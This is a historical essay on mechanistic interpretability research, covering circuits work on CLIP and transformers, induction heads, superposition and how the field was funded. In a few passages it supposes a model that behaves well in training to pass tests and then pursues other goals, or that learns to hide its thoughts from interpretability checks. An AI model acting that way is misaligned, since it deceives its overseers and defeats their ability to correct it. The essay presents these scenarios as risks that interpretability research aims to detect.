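In March 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues published a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. The model's early layers shared many features with other vision models, which Olah took as further evidence for universality. The team also found neurons in the later layers that were unlike any they had seen before.

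One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of his written name. Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The researchers called these multimodal neurons, because they respond to an idea in more than one form. Neuroscientists had reported a similar cell in people that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and for her name.

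These neurons made it harder to distinguish a neuron that represents one broad feature from a polysemantic neuron. A neuron for Barack Obama also fired a little for American flags and for Michelle Obama. The flags and Michelle Obama are obviously connected to him, unlike the cat faces and car fronts that activated one neuron in InceptionV1, but it is hard to define how close the connection must be to count as a single feature. Olah was nervous about calling the neurons concepts, though he found it tempting.

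The study gave Olah one of his better arguments for examining models without deciding beforehand what to look for. About 5% of CLIP's last layer concerned geography, which he said he would never have guessed. The team also found a neuron for almost every characteristic protected by American discrimination law, including pregnancy, religion, disability and mental health. Researchers testing CLIP for bias would probably have thought of race and gender but might not have checked whether it treated parents differently. A neuron that detects parenthood does not prove that the model discriminates against parents, but it gives researchers a reason to test for it.

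OpenAI also ran Microscope, a public website that displayed feature visualizations for the neurons of several vision models, along with real images that activated them. Researchers elsewhere could quickly look up the exact neurons that the OpenAI team had described, without having to generate the visualizations themselves.

### What the companies paid for

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability group, called the Clarity team. In a June 2020 talk, he named Schubert, Cammarata, Goh and Michael Petrov as the other members. These five wrote *Zoom In* with Shan Carter, whom Olah listed in the talk among friends at other organisations. The core team was therefore five or six people, with help from others inside and outside OpenAI.

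OpenAI paid for design and software development as well as research. Carter helped design interactive diagrams, and Petrov, Schubert and others built software for running experiments and displaying weights. The credits in these articles are unusually detailed about who thought of, drew or programmed each part, but they don't include salaries, budgets or the amount of computing power used.

The computing costs were probably small by OpenAI's standards. InceptionV1 was about five years old, and neither feature visualization nor the study of its weights required training a large new model, although Schubert did build a system that spread experiments over many machines. The larger expense was probably staff time. The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They worried at first that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for a paper, but came to think a full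 account would fill a book.

The companies also let the researchers work in public and discuss unpublished ideas with outsiders on Distill's Slack, which had more than 600 members by January 2021. Working inside a laboratory also let them collaborate with a model's creators. Alec Radford, who helped create CLIP, co-authored the study of its neurons.

It is less clear why Google and OpenAI funded the research, which had no product. The team prototyped a tool that used curve detectors to trace outlines in images, but expected existing software to do the job better.

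Olah did this work partly because he worried about companies using neural networks for important decisions without knowing how the networks reached their answers. Testing could only cover the situations people thought to test, and a model might behave well for the wrong reasons. He was also curious. He compared choosing a research topic to investing, and said he looked for ideas that other researchers undervalued. His belief that people could understand neural networks with enough effort was "a big bet" that most others were not making.

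These are a researcher's reasons, and his employers may have had different ones. OpenAI presented safety as part of its mission, which a small team trying to understand neural networks suited. *Zoom In* thanks OpenAI for institutional support and names Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, among the colleagues who had helped. Amodei later made interpretability central to Anthropic, which suggests that the team had at least one powerful sympathiser. Google had gained worldwide attention from DeepDream, and both companies competed for talented researchers who wanted to choose their own problems. The work was also cheap, since it involved only five or six people and an old model. These explanations are all plausible, but none is a record of why managers approved the work.

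### OpenAI after December 2020

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues. The articles on rebuilding the curve circuit and on CLIP's neurons came out in the next three months and listed him as a co-author, so at least some of the work in them had begun under him.

The departures were only one reason the Circuits thread ended. In 2021 Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He hoped that recurring patterns, like the rotating weights of the curve detectors, would make large models simpler to analyse than their size suggested. He also thought that if the stakes were high enough, society might pay large numbers of people to audit a network piece by piece. Nobody had tried either approach on a large language model, and AI companies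 were putting their money into language models.

OpenAI kept working on interpretability and later published research on sparse autoencoders, but it had lost the person who led the Clarity team and set much of its direction. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei listed OpenAI among the companies with "some interpretability efforts" and urged it to allocate more resources to them. Amodei runs a competitor and used the essay to recruit for his own interpretability team, so he was not a neutral judge of OpenAI's commitment.

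## Anthropic's interpretability team and its first transformer papers, 2021 to 2022

Anthropic worked on interpretability from its first year. When it announced its first funding round, Anthropic (2021) promised AI systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust." It listed circuits research and the study of CLIP's neurons among its staff's earlier work. Its interpretability researchers published their first paper in December 2021 and two influential papers in 2022. With these papers, circuits research moved from image classifiers to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later chatbots.

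### A small team in a well-funded company

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine other OpenAI employees moved to the new company, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Olah seems to have been the only one from the Clarity team. Anthropic's first interpretability paper lists 25 authors, but none of the team's other four members. Two of them, Goh and Cammarata, appear in the acknowledgments for their support and comments. Olah therefore had to build a new team. He spent 2021 trying to make sense of language models with Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda. Nanda later went to Google DeepMind.

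Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. In April 2022 the company raised another $580 million, as SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed that November, led the second round.

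The combined $704 million was investment in the whole company, not just interpretability. Anthropic said the first round would pay for computationally intensive research on large AI systems. Interpretability researchers probably received a small share, because they were few and large models are expensive to train. But they gained a lot from the rest of the spending. Anthropic trained models of up to 13 billion parameters for several projects at once, and the interpretability team could examine them at every stage of training. Elhage and others also built Garcon, an internal tool for reading and changing the activations of large models.

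Anthropic said it had about 40 staff in April 2022, again counting the whole company. The first two papers list 25 and 26 authors, but these numbers also overstate the size of the interpretability team because they include people who trained the models and ran the computers. Four people did most of the research on the first paper. By September 2022, Nanda was no longer among the authors, and Tristan Hume and Nicholas Schiefer were newly listed as core researchers alongside Elhage and Olsson.

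In 2023 the group began publishing regular research updates as the Anthropic Interpretability Team. Its role later extended to safety testing. In September 2025 Anthropic used mechanistic interpretability in its pre-release safety tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it continued this practice in 2026.

### How a transformer passes information along

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which contains the neurons and works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next.

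In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. They hoped to find simple patterns that would recur in larger models.

Their first step was to describe the transformer differently. Each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing what came before. If a token starts as the list x₀, then after two layers its list is

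x₂ = x₀ + (output of layer 1) + (output of layer 2).

The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treated it as a communication channel that lets any layer read what earlier layers have written but does no computing of its own. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while an attention head often uses only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore use separate parts of the stream without interacting, or one can read what the other wrote. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and the team found hints that some heads and neurons remove information.

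Because the layers only add to the stream, the researchers could rewrite a small model as a sum of paths from the input to the prediction and study each path separately. A model with no layers has one path, which can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The team then divided each attention head into two parts. A head has four matrices of weights, which engineers call query, key, value and output, or W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. If x_i is the list for the token in position i, the head adds to that position

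Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j,

where A_ij is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The head computes these shares from the scores x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, using a function called softmax that makes them positive and makes them add up to 1.

The four matrices only act in pairs. The query–key pair, or QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. The output–value pair, or OV circuit, determines what the head copies from them and how that changes the prediction. Researchers can therefore study the two circuits separately.

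This separation explained some odd mistakes. For example, one head might help a model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit raises both scores whether the attending word is "in" or "at", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers often found such errors by reading the weights of one-layer models.

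"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" acknowledged limits to its understanding of one-layer models. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table for a single OV circuit has around 2.5 billion entries. The paper compared understanding a one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database, where every step is clear but nobody can hold all the contents in their head.

### Two heads that predict B

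Most heads in the one-layer model copied earlier tokens to places where those tokens seemed plausible. Two-layer models had a better method, the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern and relies on another head in the layer below.

Take the sequence A B C A, where the model has to predict the fifth token and B is the right answer.

1. In the first layer, a "previous token head" looks one position back from every token and writes down what it finds. The stream at position 2 now contains "I am B" and "the token before me was A". Position 3 records that B came before it, and position 4 records C.
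2. In the second layer, the induction head works from position 4, which holds the latest A. Its QK circuit searches for a position whose *previous* token was A, and position 2 matches.
3. The head's OV circuit copies the token at position 2, which is B, and raises B's score as the next token.

For example, suppose that in the second step the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0. Softmax then gives position 2 about 98% (e⁵/(e⁵ + 3)) of the head's attention.

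An ordinary one-layer model can't do this. Its heads can attend to the earlier A but can't identify B as the token that followed it, because no earlier layer has copied A's identity into B's position.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though knowledge of English was no help there. The team also checked the weights for evidence of copying and matching. Copying heads should have OV circuits that tend to raise the score of whichever token they attend to, and matching heads should have QK circuits that favour pairs of identical tokens. A summary statistic for each property was strongly positive for all the induction heads in the model.

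A bug in the team's software hid some connections between heads in one of the paper's diagrams, and Olah later published a corrected version. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that looked at the last several tokens, so the two-head account describes only the simplest version of the circuit. Some induction heads in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, seem to work differently. In these, the first head finds the earlier A and passes on its position, and the second head looks one place further along. Researchers who see a familiar behaviour in a new model therefore can't assume that the same mechanism produces it.

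### A bump in the training curve

Language models predict a text better when they have more of the preceding text to work from, an ability known as in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might be responsible for most of this ability, even in large models.

The team followed 34 transformers through training. Some were small models of one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and some had a modified architecture. Others formed a full-scale series ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, the team compared each model's prediction error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th.

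In-context learning appeared suddenly in models with more than one layer. Before the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens, the difference between their prediction error early and late in a text was below 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. At that level, a model gives the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change left a visible bump in the training curve, which plots average error over time. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

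To see what had changed, the team gave models the opening of a Harry Potter book. After the bump, the models were better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would produce both changes.

Two things that happen together may still have a common cause. Perhaps models learn during this period to combine heads from different layers in general, and induction heads are only one result. To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

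k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1},

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer the information that normally requires a previous token head. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The most direct test was ablation, which means removing a head from a trained model and measuring what it loses. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The team had no such ablations for its full-scale models. It also had only about 15 snapshots from the training of each full-scale model, compared with 200 for each small one, so it was harder to tell when a sudden change happened. In models with MLP blocks, in-context learning could also depend on interactions between heads and neurons that nobody understood.

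Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The team also gave examples from large models. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied repeated random tokens, as expected of an induction head, and also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another head placed about 65% of its attention correctly in a task that involved matching lines such as "July bird" and "March snake" by category. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but a few selected heads can't establish how much of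 a large model's in-context learning such heads explain.

A rating of "medium" may be generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, because the claim rests mainly on timing and on resemblance to small models. The existence of induction heads is much better established. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, called the evidence for them robust but wrote that researchers still knew relatively little about how they emerge and how much they vary.

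### Five features in two dimensions

The team found attention heads easier to understand than MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It had made little progress on MLP blocks because it could interpret so few of their neurons. Olah had suspected since his work on InceptionV1 that superposition was the cause, but he knew of no unambiguous demonstration that networks store features this way.

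Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, provided one by building networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent, with value 0, with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity. The network has to compress the n numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover them:

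h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of the matrix W are the directions in which the network stores the features, and b is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features that the researchers marked as important.

Without ReLU, such a network with m dimensions can do no better than keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. The researchers gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

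The pentagon works because b and ReLU together remove small errors. For example, each column of W could have a squared length of 1.45 and every entry of b could be −0.45. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, then WᵀWx is 1.45 for A, 0.45 for its two neighbours and −1.17 for the two features on the far side. Adding b gives 1, 0 and −1.62, and ReLU turns the −1.62 into 0, so the network recovers the input. But if A and one neighbour are both present at strength 1, the network outputs 1.45 for each instead of 1.

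Such collisions are less common when features are sparse. Two or more of five independent features occur together in about 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but in only 8% at 90%. Storing an extra feature benefits the network but can cause interference, which does less harm overall when features are sparser.

As the researchers varied the features' sparsity and importance, the best arrangement changed abruptly, which they compared to a phase change such as melting. In the simplest example, with two features and one dimension, the best solution jumped between keeping only one feature and storing both as +1 and −1 on the same line. Storing both fails when the two features are present at equal strength, because they cancel out.

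Further experiments showed that networks can also compute with overlapping features. A network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse inputs, which would take 200 neurons if no neuron were shared between inputs. As the inputs became sparser, the network's neurons went from responding to one input each to responding to many. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the network had both kinds of neuron, as real networks do.

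The experiments prove that superposition can happen and make it a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons in large models, but they can't show how much superposition large models contain. The researchers found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspected that some of the geometry was peculiar to their toy models. A month later, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) pointed out that a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons. For instance, a network with enough room for every feature may store them in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

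### Why superposition looked like the main obstacle

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests can only show that it has not done so yet. Listing every feature in the model and checking that none takes part in a circuit for deception would give stronger evidence. In a network without superposition, each neuron stands for one feature, so this list is the list of neurons, but with superposition nobody knows how many features there are or where to find them.

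Superposition also undermines the rest of the circuits approach. The Clarity team could interpret the weights between curve detectors because each neuron they connected had one main meaning. Superposition makes even simple checks unreliable. A researcher might look for deception by measuring how closely a model's activations resemble those from known examples of deceptive text, but unrelated features that share directions can produce a false match.

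The team saw three ways out:

- **Build models without superposition.** This was easy in the toy models, but it made them perform worse. Real models probably gain a great deal from superposition, since language contains so many rare features. The researchers thought some of their own names, which appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens, were examples.
- **Find the features afterwards.** Researchers would leave the model alone and search its activations for a much larger set of directions. They would have to guess how many features to look for, and for a large model they would start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens.
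- **Combine the two.** Engineers would train a model with less superposition and then search it for the features that still overlap.

Anthropic had already tried something like the first approach. In June 2022 it reported that changing a model's activation function (ReLU in the toy models) increased the share of neurons that people could understand. The second approach led to the sparse autoencoders of 2023.

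Other researchers questioned whether directions were the right thing to look for. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed a different way to divide a network's activations. It also presented evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, and Olah wrote that his team was relieved that others had found this too.

Superposition may not affect all features equally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes rare features as natural candidates for it, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. That is only partly reassuring, because a model might deceive people very rarely, and features related to deception could then be in superposition too. Four years after the toy models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits them with formalising superposition but still calls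 polysemanticity a pervasive challenge in the most advanced models.

### Exercises, videos and small models for newcomers

The move to language models probably attracted more people to the field. GPT-3 had drawn wide attention in 2020, and anyone worried about such systems could now study the same kind of network instead of an old image classifier. The papers also began with models small enough for people outside a large company to train, and the team released a notebook for reproducing several of the toy-model results.

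With Distill on hiatus, the team published on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Besides papers, the site offered exercises, "very rough informal talks" on video, and PySvelte, a free tool for making interactive diagrams. The exercises asked readers to work out how a network's weights could carry out simple algorithms. The first paper thanks an outside reader, Tuomas Oikarinen, for finding several typos in them.

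Self-publishing let the researchers release work that a conference might have considered unfinished. Olsson and colleagues said they wanted to make it normal to report indirect evidence even when it was inconclusive. The website also had space for comments, replications and corrections, including the one about the faulty diagram. But no independent reviewer had to approve a paper before it was published, so the researchers' own warnings mattered more.

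People outside Anthropic turned the papers into teaching material. *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* is a recorded discussion for people who have not read the original paper. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, made the 2021 framework one of three core readings in part of a course. The lab described it as the post that introduced the residual stream, the QK and OV circuits and other fundamental ideas.

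In February 2023 Olah summarised the follow-up work, much of which came from outside Anthropic. Several researchers had reproduced the general results on induction heads. Others had traced a more complex circuit of attention heads or found a single neuron that helped a model predict the word "an". But most outsiders could not repeat the largest experiments because Anthropic had not released its 13-billion-parameter model or the snapshots of its training.

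## Grants, public money and investors outside the large laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic paid for their own circuits research. Researchers elsewhere needed outside funding, and the first large offer came in October 2021, two months before Anthropic's interpretability team published its first paper. Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund the Distill prize, invited proposals on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their designers intended. Interpretability was one of four research directions in the call.

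Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the call, offered up to $1 million per project over two years. Anyone could apply by 10 January 2022, including people in industry and people working alone. Grantees would send in a three-page report every six months. The grants were not renewable, but Open Philanthropy might invite grantees who did outstanding work to apply for larger ones.

Beckstead and Bergal also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models. This was of little use to interpretability researchers, who need a model's activations and weights as well as the text it produces. In their call, Beckstead and Bergal could point these researchers only to much smaller public models, such as GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

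### Olah's case for reading networks like code

Olah wrote the interpretability part of the call, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted as *Interpretability*. He was working at Anthropic by then and had set the direction of circuits research inside two companies, and in the call he also described what outsiders should do.

He divided the possible safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown problems. Developers can anticipate a known problem or see it in a model's behaviour, so they can test for it and train it away with human feedback. They can't do this for a problem they never thought to test for. In the extreme case, a model could recognise that it is in training, behave well enough to pass the tests, and pursue other goals after its release.

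Programmers also face unforeseen faults, and they catch many by reading the code. Olah wanted researchers to turn trained networks into algorithms that people could read in the same way. He cited the study of CLIP's neurons as evidence that this could reveal surprises. A neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely, and one for LGBT topics did the same for "I feel accepted". Such findings are only weak evidence that researchers could catch a model that was hiding its goals, since CLIP was not hiding anything.

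Olah attached conditions to the money. Projects had to map a network's parameters to algorithms, work on standard networks and avoid assuming in advance what the network computes. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a loose account of the whole. The method also had to be able to cover a whole network given enough human effort, so the work could not grow exponentially with model size. A project that only trained probes would probably have failed to meet these conditions, because the researcher decides in advance what a probe should detect.

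The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely. Olah suggested three ways to define this:

1. Researchers have a theory of every neuron and can prove it layer by layer. If h_l(x) is what the theory predicts for layer l, they show that the weights turn h_l(x) into h_{l+1}(x).
2. They can explain every parameter, for example why the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector are positive only at the bottom.
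3. They can rebuild the network by hand from their theory, without consulting the original.

He thought the work on curve circuits had roughly met all three definitions for one small part of InceptionV1, but nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. The first definition is also hard to apply in practice because real theories are approximate, and small errors in one layer can grow in the next.

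Scale was the main weakness Olah acknowledged. GPT-3 has about 3.5 million times as many parameters as the curve circuit. Symmetries such as the curve detectors' rotating weights had simplified some circuits by a factor of up to 50. Simplifying all of GPT-3 by a factor of 50 would still leave the equivalent of 70,000 curve circuits. Olah suggested that researchers might also find that only a small part of a model matters for safety.

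Polysemantic neurons were the other obstacle. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor has good reason to suspect bias. But if the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron also responds to cars and waterfalls, the positive weight between them might only reflect that cars have wheels.

### Christiano changes his mind

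Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, responded in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. He described the comments as off-the-cuff and said he was not an expert. He wrote that he was much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and that Olah deserved "a lot of epistemic credit" for championing it in the meantime. Christiano was well known in AI safety, so his support probably helped the approach gain acceptance among people who cared about alignment but had never done interpretability research.

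His main reason was that even partial understanding could give a clear warning of danger. He was less sure that developers could use interpretability during training, because a model penalised for appearing to think certain thoughts would learn to hide them.

Christiano's favourite result was a small experiment in *Curve Circuits*. Setting the curve neurons in InceptionV1 to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with handwritten curve detectors recovered about half of that loss. He thought that replacing part of a network without making it worse was the right test of understanding, but he had several doubts about this example. The sample was small enough that the result could be noise. Setting neurons to zero might do unusual damage, in which case even a crude substitute could recover half of the loss. And curve detectors might be among the easiest neurons to replace.

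He advised newcomers to "finish the job" on curve detectors before trying anything harder. He also worried less than Olah about scale, because he thought researchers rarely understood anything well in the first place and could probably automate the steps once they did. He feared that projects would move to larger models too early, since the easiest parts of a model get easier to interpret with size while the hardest parts get harder.

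### Who received the grants

Open Philanthropy made its awards in April 2022. Its grant record, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, lists 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002, but not what each received. Six seem to have won awards for interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. An equal split among all 24 would have given these six about $3.6 million combined, though the real shares may have been very different. Bau, Belilovsky, Fong and Grosse worked at universities, and none of the six had belonged to the Clarity team.

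Further grants followed, mostly to universities. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays for most of them. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021, so his money supported interpretability inside and outside the large laboratories.

The table starts with Bau's award under the 2021 call. It includes a post for Sam Marks, which Open Philanthropy recorded as *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The month of the grant to Atticus Geiger's group comes from Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work*. The dates of the Harvard and Stanford grants come from *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* and *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* on Longterm Wiki, a site that copies the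 funder's database.

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Part of $14,459,002 | David Bau, Northeastern University | Project under the 2021 call | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | $562,128 over two years | David Bau, Northeastern | Interpreting large language models | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2023 | $116,072 | Northeastern | Postdoctoral post for Sam Marks in Bau's lab | Open Philanthropy |
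| January 2024 | $1,000,000 over two years | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard University | Whether language models form internal models of the user and of themselves | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $1,095,017 over two years | David Bau, Northeastern | Interpreting large language models | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2024 | $737,000 over two years | Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, led by Atticus Geiger | Research, free course materials and a mentoring programme | Open Philanthropy |
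| April 2025 | $743,500 | Christopher Potts, Stanford University | Interpretability research | Longterm Wiki |

Without the first row, the grants total about $4.25 million. Northeastern received roughly 42% of that, which made Bau's lab the main academic beneficiary. Bau had co-written ROME, which Nanda's glossary placed outside mechanistic interpretability, but that apparently didn't matter to the largest funder. Olah's prompt included the question of how language models store facts, which was also the subject of ROME. Another question was how far a model represents the mental state of the people it talks to, and the Harvard project studied something similar.

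Smaller sums came from elsewhere. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, granted $110,000 to Wattenberg and Viégas from its fund for reducing long-term risks. Its explanation of the grant, *AI interpretability research at Harvard University*, cites Wattenberg's contribution to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Open Philanthropy also paid $1,557,000 towards the running costs of Timaeus, a group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how training shapes models. It gave $30,000 for an online course on mechanistic interpretability, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*, and it also funded Redwood Research and the MATS mentoring programme.

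It is hard to say how much of the resulting research would have happened without the grants. Bau, Wattenberg and Geiger all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but Bau and Wattenberg were already established researchers before they were funded. The money for Marks paid for something more specific, a university post for a young researcher to work on mechanistic interpretability. He later joined Anthropic.

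### A shared machine for studying large models

A grant of half a million dollars can pay for students, but it buys little of the hardware that very large models need. Each parameter usually takes two bytes of memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, therefore needs about 810 gigabytes for its weights alone, more than fits on ten high-end 80-gigabyte chips. Someone also has to write the software that divides the model among the chips.

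In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million award of public money to Northeastern for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared facility that any field could use, with Bau as principal investigator. The award was more than twice the combined value of the separate grants in the table. NSF listed medicine, neuroscience, linguistics and the humanities among the fields that could benefit.

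NSF is committing the $9 million in stages. The federal award record, which HigherGov reproduces in *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows an initial $1,609,400 and a total of $6,191,643 committed by August 2025. The award runs until April 2028. When NSF announced it, an NSF official said it fitted the aims of President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the award was still active in August.

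With NDIF, a scientist can run an experiment on a large model from a laptop, as Northeastern University explained in *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, described how it works:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code with NNsight, a free software library, to say which activations to read or change.
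2. NNsight does not run the code yet. It records the steps as an "intervention graph", a list of operations and of the points where they connect to the model.
3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF's servers, where the model is already in memory.
4. The servers run the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
5. NDIF sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

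The graph must not contain a loop. For example, an experiment can't use a late layer's output to change an earlier layer in the same run, because that output depends on the earlier layer.

In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave a small Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then continued with a word of opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The same few lines of code would work on a model fifty times larger, with the extra computation running on the servers.

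On an ordinary university supercomputer, each user reserves machines and loads a separate copy of the model. NDIF's users share one copy, which saves loading time and memory. Access is free, and the hosted models have included Llama 3.1 405B and versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The computers belong to a centre at the University of Illinois. NSF also funds a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

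Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that academics needed this because they were studying models far behind the best available. For each of 184 interpretability papers, they looked up how the largest open model studied had scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open models existed.

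They concluded that engineering and infrastructure might be part of the reason. That is likely, but researchers can also choose a small model deliberately. Christiano had recommended using one, and Anthropic's first transformer paper used models with at most two layers. The share of weak models therefore overstates how many researchers wanted a large model and could not get one.

NDIF also can't give researchers access to the internals of the models that matter most to the companies. On its website, the project contrasts itself with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose users can send inputs and receive outputs but can't see or alter anything in between. An academic with an NDIF account can examine the internals of Llama but still has to rely on Anthropic for any information about Claude's.

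### Government money for alignment

Governments have usually funded interpretability as part of broader programmes. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has supported 60 outside projects on alignment. In one, on "mechanism and information design", the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study the rules and incentives that might keep an AI system in check, according to AISI. Despite its name, the project doesn't study neurons or circuits. The total funding for such a programme is therefore a poor measure of what a government spends on interpretability.

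In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan made interpretability an explicit aim of US policy, calling for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the defence department's research agency. The plan set policy but did not itself award any money. NDIF remains the clearest case of a government paying for the field's equipment.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted by 2025

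Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a second large call for technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months and said it could spend much more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants only had to write 300 words for the first stage.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 research areas and starred the ones the funder most wanted to support. Seven areas formed a group called "model transparency", which included monitoring activations, finding features, building toy models and designing benchmarks for interpretability. Interpretability seems to have had a larger place than in 2021, when it was one of four directions, but only one of the seven transparency areas had a star, compared with four of the five on attacking and defending models. Open Philanthropy also discouraged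 proposals for more transparent architectures, which Olah had invited in 2021.

The starred area was the use of "white-box" techniques, which draw on a model's internals, for practical tasks such as steering its behaviour or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Open Philanthropy said it chose this area because applications of interpretability "have so far been limited" and researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It was now willing to fund "useful kludges" as well as work towards deeper understanding.

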